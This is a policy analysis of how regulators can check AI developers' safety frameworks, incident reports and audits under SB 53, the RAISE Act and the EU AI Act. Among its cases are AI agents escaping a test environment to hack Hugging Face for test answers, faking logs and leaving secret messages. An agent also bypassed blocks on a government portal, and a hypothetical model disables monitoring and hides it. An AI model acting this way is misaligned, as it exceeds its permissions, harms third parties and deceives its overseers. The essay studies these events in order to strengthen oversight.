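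The dispute resumed in July, when OpenAI models operated for days without direction and broke into another company's systems. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* that Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy. OpenAI later described new safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model, including a compulsory alignment evaluation before wider internal use. The dispute was about measures of this kind, but their later introduction doesn't settle whether the framework required them in February.

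### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as its framework under SB 53. The document covers four kinds of risk and sets three tiers for most of them. OpenAI kept using the Preparedness Framework as its own approach, which it said goes beyond current legal requirements in some respects.

In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times, with the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the system cards for these models mention no tiers and have no sections corresponding to the four risks. The cards do include results under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI again said it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness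 Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". This is a weaker commitment than the one Forlini describes, which is to give each new model a tier in all four categories. OpenAI set no tiers for harmful manipulation and called most of its tiers for loss of control "exploratory". It promised to publish "details of these assessments" at launch, which does not clearly include a tier number.

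For some risks, the missing number also makes little difference, because OpenAI reused much of the wording of its older levels.

| Risk | Closest level in the Preparedness Framework | What a reader loses without the tier |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Tier 2 is close to High, and Tier 3 to Critical | Little |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tier 2 matches High, and Tier 3 matches Critical | Little |
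| Loss of control | Only a partial match, through the category for AI self-improvement | Possibly the whole assessment |
| Harmful manipulation | None | Nothing, because there are no tiers |

The complaint is therefore strongest on loss of control. OpenAI stated without qualification in the new framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from this risk. SB 53 also requires it to publish a summary of such assessments and their results. If the system cards contain nothing on the subject, OpenAI either did not make the estimate or did not publish a summary, and either omission would be hard to defend.

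OpenAI may have a defense, since SB 53 does not require particular headings. The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex reported tests of sabotage and deception without calling them loss of control. An official could resolve much of this by asking OpenAI what loss-of-control estimate it made before each release and where the public can read it.

OpenAI's choice of the newer document may matter more than the missing tiers. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development if a model reaches the Critical level, until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In the Frontier Governance Framework, no tier triggers a particular safeguard, and OpenAI promises only "appropriate safety mitigations". If only the newer document counts under SB 53, the state can no longer enforce the sentence at the centre of the February dispute as part of OpenAI's framework. The state could argue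 that both documents count, because OpenAI wrote that they "together describe" its practices. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would apply to both either way.

In February, the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it does not appear to have announced a decision on either complaint since, so both remain allegations. Outsiders also can't check much of what OpenAI does with its models internally. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, a late amendment removed assessments of internal use from the public disclosures and made the summaries sent to the state confidential.

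### Anthropic's rewrite

A developer can also weaken a commitment openly. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy consisted largely of promises to add certain safeguards or pause if a model reached a certain dangerous capability. In February 2026, Anthropic published a third version without the core promise to pause. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

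Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he did not think this had led the company to make unreasonable judgements. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Both men's remarks come from Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, which is not a neutral source.

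Karnofsky makes a serious point that when a test result can stop a company's main product, the people interpreting it are under pressure to read it as harmless. A less demanding promise may therefore produce more honest tests. But the same argument would justify weakening almost any burdensome rule. Anthropic could instead have kept the promise and had outsiders interpret the results.

Gallagher cites a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. She also argues that Anthropic's policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone. That is close to Kaplan's own explanation and is an argument for common rules.

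Anthropic's rewrite of its policy did not test SB 53's rules on amendments, because the policy was not its framework under that law. Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for that purpose shortly before the law took effect. According to Gallagher, that framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Even if the policy had been the legal framework, Anthropic could have made the same change by publishing it with a justification.

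A ban on weakening a framework would create a ratchet effect, so a law could instead delay each change for a few months and keep the old version in force for any model already in training. It could also require the firm, when justifying a change, to list the current and planned models that would have faced stricter duties under the old version.

### How courts came to accept employers' procedures

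Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Act banned discrimination at work but left much unclear about how employers should comply. Many adopted equal-opportunity policies and internal complaint procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers came to treat these as what the law required, and judges gradually did the same. Edelman called this process "legal endogeneity", because the organisations a law regulates end up shaping its meaning.

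In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman, Krieger and colleagues analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges became more likely to treat the mere presence of formal structures, such as grievance procedures, as evidence that an employer had not discriminated. This was most likely when the plaintiff had little power, or when judges had to rule on features of an organisation that are hard to observe.

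Complaint procedures can still be useful, and an employer with a good one deserves credit for it. California's Attorney General is also a much stronger plaintiff than most dismissed employees. But a model's autonomy is at least as hard for a judge to observe as an employer's motives. In its February reply, OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had "completed our full testing and governance process". A court would need to examine the results of that process and whether it was adequate, because its existence doesn't settle the complaint.

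Under SB 53, industry habits could become the legal standard in two ways. First, developers must describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and the few companies the law covers make up much of that industry. Second, the good-faith defence depends on what was "reasonable under the circumstances", which a court may judge by what other developers do. If they all reserve the right to use risk tiers only where practicable, that reservation may begin to look like normal practice.

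### Banks that estimate their own risk

Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money, so they can absorb losses. Under the international rules known as Basel II, a bank can use its own models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default, if its supervisor approves the models. Riskier loans require more capital, so a bank that reports lower risk can lend more.

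A bank's capital ratio is its capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. A bank with €9 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 9 percent. If new estimates reduce the risk-weighted assets to €75 billion, the ratio rises to 12 percent, although the bank has raised no money and still holds the same loans.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2016), by Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, compares German bank loans covered by the banks' own models with loans still under the standard rules. A bank could have both because the banks adopted their models in stages. The models underestimated actual default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Loans under the models defaulted more often than the others but required less capital. The banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk. The version published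 in 2022 reports that banks with more to gain understated their risk by more.

*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), by Matthew Plosser and João Santos, examines syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to the same borrower and each estimates the risk itself. Differences between those estimates can't come from differences between borrowers. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk, and the same bank tended to report lower risk when it had less capital. Across a whole portfolio, the gap in estimated default probability was as large as 1 percentage point. A gap that size could raise a typical capital ratio by up to 33 percent, the same proportion as in the example above.

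Supervisors had approved these bank models, but nobody approves a framework under SB 53. Loans also default often enough for researchers to compare predictions with results, but they can't do this for catastrophes that have never happened. Bias in AI risk assessments could therefore be larger than in banking and harder to find.

A regulator can still borrow both research designs. It could give every developer the same test results and ask what level its framework would assign them, as Plosser and Santos compared estimates for the same loan. It could also compare what a developer tells the state with what it tells customers, much as German banks' interest rates revealed what the banks believed. OpenAI opened its system card by describing GPT-5.3-Codex as suited to "long-running tasks". The framework defines autonomy narrowly enough that this is not a contradiction, but an official could fairly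 ask OpenAI to explain the difference.

Banking regulators eventually limited how much banks could gain from using their own models. In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed that a bank's risk-weighted assets under its own models must be at least 72.5 percent of the figure under the standard rules. If the standard figure in the example is €100 billion, the bank's €75 billion would still pass, so the limit reduces the incentive but doesn't remove it. A law on AI could similarly require certain safeguards at the highest danger level and let developers choose the methods. Gallagher would go further and have a separate expert body write the standards under government supervision, as happens in American accounting.

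### Testing a framework sentence by sentence

The first step is to mark every sentence that commits the developer to something it could fail to do. "We will not deploy a model at this level without these safeguards" is a commitment, while "we may seek outside input" is not. Many sentences in a framework only describe aims or current practice. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) uses an "affordance analysis" to separate what a policy requires people to do from what it only allows. The conclusion in its title may be too harsh, since the framework requires a halt to development at the Critical level. However, OpenAI's leaders decide whether a model has reached that level.

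The reader should then write down what triggers each commitment and who decides whether the trigger has occurred. Four of OpenAI's commitments show how much these two details can matter.

| Commitment | Trigger | Who decides | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use (Preparedness Framework) | High cyber capability and, on OpenAI's reading, long-range autonomy | Safety Advisory Group recommends, OpenAI's leaders decide | No robust test of autonomy as of February 2026 |
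| Halt to further development (Preparedness Framework) | Critical capability | The same | OpenAI writes the safeguard standards that end the halt |
| Estimating risks with tiers (Frontier Governance Framework) | Where "appropriate and practicable" | Not specified | OpenAI can find the tiers impracticable |
| No release while the remaining risk is unacceptable (Frontier Governance Framework) | Risk above the acceptable level | OpenAI, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group and outside experts | No fixed level |

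A numerical trigger is clearer, but the developer may still dispute what it covers. In August 2025, before SB 53 applied, xAI adopted a rule against deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, saying the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later xAI model scored 49 percent. One result just under the limit doesn't show that the company aimed for it, but a regulator could investigate by asking for the scores of earlier versions.

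The trigger can also depend on what the developer counts as a new model. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026, an updated mode of its Gemini 3 model scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that the earlier evaluations still applied because the mode ran on the older model, and that additional evaluations had confirmed it was safe. Gallagher suspects that the mode was already running on the next model. Since the trigger is an increase in performance, the official should ask to see the additional evaluations whichever model the mode ran on.

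The reader should also look for clauses that let a firm drop a commitment. OpenAI's framework lets it lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions do limit OpenAI, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

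A company can follow its own framework fully even if the framework requires too little, so a reader also needs a standard from outside the company. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. An official could use such a list to find subjects on which a framework contains no commitment.

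Finally, the reader should compare the framework with the previous version, including any passages that have moved to another document. In April 2025, OpenAI split its old category for autonomous models. It kept formal danger levels for AI self-improvement but moved long-range autonomy to a list of subjects for further research, because it thought its account of the danger was not yet mature. Ten months later, the company's defence depended on long-range autonomy, for which it had no formal threshold. Nothing suggests that OpenAI planned this, but a comparison of the two versions would have shown the gap beforehand. For each later change, an official should compare its date with the dates of the model's test results and release, and ask for the internal drafts if the change followed an unwelcome result.

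## Judging what a firm reports and what it leaves out

A developer can follow its safety framework, report every incident the law covers and still tell the state very little. According to Counsel Stack, a legal database with a copy of the statute, an incident report under SB 53 has only four items. They are the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. New York's RAISE Act has the same four, as IRMI, an insurance publisher, sets out. An invented report like this one would arguably satisfy both laws:

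> On 3 May, during internal use, one of our models switched off part of our monitoring and hid this from staff. We believe this showed materially increased catastrophic risk. We restored the monitoring on 5 May.

Every sentence could be true, and the state still would not learn how the company noticed, whether it had happened before, what the model did during those two days, or whether staff were still using it. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists other details that current laws don't require, such as how hard the controls were to defeat and what instructions and incentives the model had.

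Outsiders can't easily fill these gaps because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary with anonymised totals. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. A total of zero could mean that nothing serious happened, that firms read the definition narrowly, or that they didn't look for incidents.

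### What counts and when the clock starts

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. The EU AI Act instead uses the term "serious incident", and its voluntary Code of Practice adds detailed deadlines.

| Rule | What the developer must report | What starts the clock | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from loss of control; deception of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Discovery of the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
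| RAISE Act | The same | The developer determines, or reasonably believes, that an incident occurred | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Not specified | Without undue delay |
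| EU Code of Practice | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other harms |

Three of the four American categories require actual harm. Arnold and Llerena object that governments would usually hear about harm on that scale anyway, and that an incident report is most useful before anyone gets hurt. They also point out that the requirement in the deception category is circular, because a developer has to report an event only if it shows increased risk, but the state may need the report to find out whether it does.

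The EU Act's own definition of a serious incident also depends on harm. The Code sets a deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, including some that the Act doesn't clearly cover, but a voluntary code can't widen the Act. A developer that hasn't signed the Code could argue that a break-in that causes none of the listed harms is not a serious incident.

SB 53's reporting deadline runs from the "discovery" of an incident, but it is unclear what counts as discovery. Suppose an engineer flags strange behaviour on 1 March and the company's lawyers conclude on 1 April that it meets the definition of an incident. The report is due on 16 March if the engineer's flag counts as discovery, or 16 April if the lawyers' conclusion does. Using the later date would reward a slow investigation. New York's wording is better here because it refers to when a company reasonably believes that an incident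 occurred, which may be well before it is sure.

A company that never examines its logs may find no incidents to report. The EU Act addresses this by requiring providers of models with systemic risk to track serious incidents as well as report them. SB 53 only requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it identifies them.

The first report also matters less if a fuller one must follow. Under the Code, a signatory updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then sends a final report within 60 days. In California, a developer that learns more after its first report "may" file an amended one.

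### The July intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help, days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

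Nobody was killed or injured, so under SB 53 only the deception category could apply. That category has three parts, and in July Arnold and Llerena found all of them uncertain.

The rule requires that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. At the time, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. A developer could also argue that a model pursuing a test score by every available means isn't deceiving anyone. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute similarly thought the word "rogue" confused autonomy with a badly designed reward, Common Dreams reported in *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. But in late August, METR found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San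 Francisco news site. Faking a log that the developer uses for monitoring looks a lot like the deception the rule describes.

The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's evaluation tested hacking skills and, as far as is known, was not meant to provoke deception, so this condition is probably met.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the event must show materially increased catastrophic risk. The damage was far below what the law counts as catastrophic, but the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk lists as routes to such harm. OpenAI called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident", so it would be awkward for the company to argue that the event revealed nothing new about the risk.

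Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He spoke before METR published its findings about the logs, and the office does not appear to have said whether they changed its view. Those findings make the case for a duty to report stronger than his answer suggests, though it could still fail on the question of catastrophic risk. If the duty did apply and OpenAI discovered the incident by 21 July, its report was due by 5 August.

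New York's law was not yet in force. It would have raised the same arguments, with a deadline of about 24 July.

OpenAI has signed the EU's Code, which allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so an initial report would have been due by about 26 July. However, the unreleased model may have been outside the AI Act because OpenAI used it only internally. The Act more clearly covers GPT-5.6 if the preview OpenAI released in June was available in the EU. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission appears to have said publicly whether the AI Office received a report.

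OpenAI did tell the public, and it let the AI research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigate. But according to Mission Local, the investigators could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. The public therefore knows a lot about what the agents did, but much less about what OpenAI's managers knew and when they knew it.

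That gap is central to the lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed on 16 November. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping, and that the attack was one of "80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair business practices, which don't depend on whether SB 53 required a report. No court has ruled on any of this yet.

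OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law. The company wants developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for behaviour that might get past another organisation's defences "and compromise the third party's confidential information", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That would cover the Hugging Face attack, but because of the word "and", it might not cover an agent that broke in and deleted files without reading anything confidential. A drafter who borrows the proposal should change "and" to "or" and require a report as well as monitoring.

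### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, US time, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine in an internal test. It got around repeated blocks on a Medicare statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, a government agency, and read files that were not public. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses nearly 100 pages of government emails and texts to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team found the incident during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and had documented it by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, Australian time. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts".

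Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay, which Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* puts at 84 days. That figure counts from the American date of the access to the Australian date of the email. Using either country's time for both dates, the delay was 83 days. One day makes little difference here, but it would under a 72-hour deadline, so a rule that sets one needs to specify the time zone.

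SB 53 almost certainly didn't require a report. Nobody was hurt, and the agent got around Services Australia's controls, while the law's deception category covers only the developer's own controls. The same would have been true under the RAISE Act, had it been in force. Under the EU's Code, much depends on whether the breach was "serious". Services Australia rated its impact as low, so OpenAI could reasonably say it wasn't. But an official could argue that it was, because an AI agent had run commands on a government server without permission.

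If OpenAI became aware of the incident on 12 August, its report would have been due on 15 August in New York, 17 August under the Code or 27 August in California, had any of these rules applied. OpenAI sent its email on 10 September, two weeks after the last deadline. The reports would have gone to the regulator, however, and none of the three rules generally requires a developer to tell the organisation its model broke into. This is a serious omission, since that organisation has to fix the problem. Australian law may impose other duties, and a government taskforce is examining whether anyone committed an offence.

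OpenAI was fairly specific in its email, explaining that a model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions, read parts of internal files and created a small test file. But OpenAI presented this as a "security vulnerability" and sent it to a mailbox for tips from the public, which attracted hoaxes and was checked once a day. Staff first looked at the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the problem on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of it on 19 September. Albanese said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch here".

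Services Australia was not eager for publicity either. Its head of information security planned to ask OpenAI to agree that nothing about the breach would be published "without mutual agreement". A regulator therefore can't assume that a victim will disclose a breach if the developer doesn't.

On 16 September, OpenAI published its own framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, along with six incident reports, none of which covered the Medicare case. According to Tom's Hardware, cases that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", in which OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. There is good reason to keep a flaw out of the news until its owner has fixed it, and the portal was still online until the evening of 15 September. That justifies a delay in telling the public, but not in privately warning the owner.

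The public still does not know what day someone at OpenAI first saw the evidence, what the company did between 12 August and 10 September, how much compute went into the model, or whether OpenAI told any AI regulator.

### Summaries, schedules and redactions

Incidents are rare, so most of what a state learns about internal models should come from routine reports. SB 53 requires a large developer to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a duty gives firms a reason to assess less, or less rigorously, unless the law sets a minimum.

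The summaries are due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies in writing. Suppose a developer chooses to report once a year and replaces its main internal model every four months. Each summary would cover three models, two of which staff had already stopped using. Even a three-month schedule can miss the whole period when a model is used only internally. If the best internal models are about two months ahead of public ones, as METR has estimated, a developer could start using a model internally the day after sending one summary and release it before the next is due.

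Slower reporting has advantages. Arnold and Llerena cite the argument, made by METR among others, that regular reports save time and remove the temptation to rush an assessment before a launch. The state could accept a longer interval if the developer sends a short notice whenever it puts a more capable model into wide internal use.

California's SB 53 lets developers redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and must keep the unredacted version for five years. But those duties apply only to redactions, so a developer that leaves a failed test out of a summary does not have to explain the omission under them. A regulator should compare the summary with the list of assessments behind it.

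The trade-secret argument is weaker for reports that go only to the state, since those are confidential. A developer may still fear leaks, and the law requires the office to let only staff who need the reports on internal use see them.

### A company that challenges the duty itself

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has openly contested a California reporting law in court. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, covering twelve topics. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, their size, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, and when the developer collected them. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and reaches back to systems released since the start of 2022. xAI sued three days before it took effect.

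Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* sets out the company's three arguments. First, the company argues that California is violating its free-speech rights by forcing it to speak and by discriminating on the basis of viewpoint. It wants the court to apply "strict scrutiny", under which the state must show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. Few disclosure laws would survive that test. Second, it argues that publishing trade secrets destroys their value, so the state would be taking its property without compensation. Third, it argues that the law is too vague to follow.

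California replies that the summaries are factual statements about a product, and that a less demanding test should apply. It says they help people compare systems and judge where biases might come from. It also argues that xAI hasn't identified any specific secret it would have to reveal. xAI counters that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial list of sources. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) covers both sides' filings.

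On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, he accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's claims "generalized" and "abstract" because the company hadn't shown how its data differed from its competitors'. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries, which weakens xAI's position somewhat, though a company with unusual data sources could have more to lose by disclosing them.

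The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI and mentioned the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. One judge also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the duty remains in force.

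A broad free-speech ruling for xAI could also endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Their requirements for public frameworks and transparency reports would probably be more vulnerable than those for confidential incident reports, against which the trade-secret argument in particular is much weaker.

The case also shows a trade-off for drafters. Open-ended topics allow thin answers and make it easier to call the law vague, while detailed questions make a trade-secret claim more plausible. OpenAI's AB 2013 summary describes the data for all its systems in broad categories such as public material, partnerships and synthetic data, and xAI has published a similarly broad summary. A law could avoid much of the problem by requiring a short public summary and a detailed confidential one.

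### Injuries missing from employers' records

American employers have to record work injuries that need more than first aid, and the official national injury survey relies on those records. Under the federal rules, closing a cut with adhesive strips is first aid but stitching it is medical treatment, so the choice of treatment can decide whether an injury is recorded. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed occupational health practitioners for a 2009 report. More than a third said they had been pressured to provide too little treatment so that an injury would not have to be recorded.

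In *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?* (2006), Kenneth Rosenman and colleagues matched the national survey's records for Michigan from 1999 to 2001 with other sources, such as workers' compensation claims. The survey had missed 61 percent of the injuries and illnesses they found.

Some cases would appear in none of the sources, so Rosenman and colleagues also used a method called capture-recapture. Suppose one list has 100 injuries, another has 80, and 40 are on both. The first list has half of the cases on the second. If it also has half of all cases, there are about 200, although the two lists together contain only 140. Using this method, they estimated that the national system missed up to 68 percent of cases. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. If it does, the true total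 is higher than the estimate.

These figures don't measure employers' dishonesty, because workers often don't report injuries and an illness may appear years after the exposure that caused it. *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008) measured employers' own behaviour more directly. It compared the injury logs of 38 construction contractors with medical claims for the same workers, and surveyed 1,390 employees about how seriously their companies took safety. Companies with a poor safety climate had left 81 percent of eligible injuries out of their logs, compared with 47 percent at companies with a good one. A company with a short log may therefore have had few injuries, or it may have left many out.

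There are too few AI incidents to estimate the total reliably, but it would still help a regulator to compare a developer's reports with lists of break-ins recorded by security agencies, cloud providers and the organisations affected. Hugging Face would have been on such a list because it caught the intrusion itself. The Medicare portal would not have been on one until OpenAI's email arrived, so a regulator also needs access to the developer's own logs.

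### Signs of a thin report

A short first report isn't suspicious in itself. After 72 hours, a company may know very little, and engineers who are still containing an incident shouldn't be writing long reports. The follow-up report is a fairer test. The most useful document to request is probably the list of events that staff considered reporting but decided not to, with the reason for each. A developer with no such list either had no doubtful cases, which is hard to believe of a company running billions of tests, or kept no record of how it decided them.

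A report of "no evidence" of a problem is reassuring only if the records would have shown the problem had it occurred. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents had altered their records.

| Sign | Question for the developer |
|---|---|
| It states that an event didn't qualify but gives few facts | Which part of the definition was not met, and what finding would have changed your answer? |
| It gives one date of discovery | When did a system first record the event, when did a person first see it, and when did you decide whether to report it? |
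| An outsider noticed first | Which of your alerts should have caught this, and what happened to them? |
| It relies on "no evidence" of harm | What did you search, for what period, and could the model have changed those records? |
| It calls an intrusion a vulnerability or a test result | What did the model do without permission, and to whose systems? |
| It covers fewer assessments than the last one | Which assessments did you cancel, shorten or replace, and why? |
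| Its schedule is longer than the life of an internal model | Which models did staff start and stop using between summaries? |
| It treats a whole topic as a trade secret | What exactly is the secret, and why can't you give it to us in confidence? |
| It cites an outside investigation | What did you ask the investigators not to examine, and who has examined it since? |

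## Checking reports and penalising false ones

A developer can give false answers to all of those questions if it expects nobody to check. Economists working in India have run a field experiment to test how checking affects reports and the conduct being reported.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to file an environmental audit every year. A private audit firm visits the plant three times, measures what the plant releases into the air and water, and sends the readings to the plant and the state pollution board. The plant chooses and pays the firm. The rules included protections against dishonesty. The board recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify a firm that filed inaccurate reports. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three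 years in a row.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these protections had largely failed. They estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in their sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and both plants and auditors said a report could be bought for as little as 10,000 to 15,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

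With the pollution board's cooperation, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants. They left 240 under the old system and randomly chose 233 for a new one, which differed in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
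4. In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges made the same visits to a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors did not know their readings might be checked. Those auditors had reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat readings showed that 59 percent did. The auditors had also placed 73 percent of plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where the colleges found only 19 percent. Most of these plants were just under the limit only in the auditors' reports, much like the French firms that declared 49 employees.

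Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. They were still not fully honest, putting 39 percent of particle readings in the range just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the repeat visits. Duflo and colleagues also found the improvement when they compared reports by the same audit firm working under both systems at once. The same firms were more truthful when the pool paid them than when their clients did, so the false reports probably had more to do with the contract than with the auditors' character.

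The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants), and the dirtiest plants had cut their emissions the most. An honest report exposed those plants to the board's harshest penalties, which it reserved for readings far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, the board had cut off water or electricity to about 10 percent of the plants in the sample. Better audits might have reduced pollution much less if the board had rarely punished anyone.

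The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The researchers argue that they depend on one another, because a well-paid auditor could still take a bribe without repeat visits, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients without random assignment. They also cite research on hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher pay reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely. The reform made reports more accurate but did not persuade more plants to file them. About 70 percent did so in both groups.

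A state could copy this for AI by charging covered developers a levy, assigning their auditors, setting the auditors' fee and having a second team repeat some of the auditors' work. Suppose an auditor reports ten test results and the second team repeats two of them at random. If one result is false, the second team has a 20 percent chance of checking it. If three are false, the chance of checking at least one is 53 percent.

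There are two obvious difficulties. The first is that there are only a handful of developers and not many more capable evaluators, so the same people would keep meeting and a developer could guess its next auditor. The second is that a particle reading has a true value that a second visitor can measure, while a finding of "materially increased catastrophic risk" is a judgement. Repeat checks suit compute totals, test scores and activity logs. For judgements, the regulator could have two teams assess the same evidence separately and investigate where they disagree.

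### Checks that a firm can see coming

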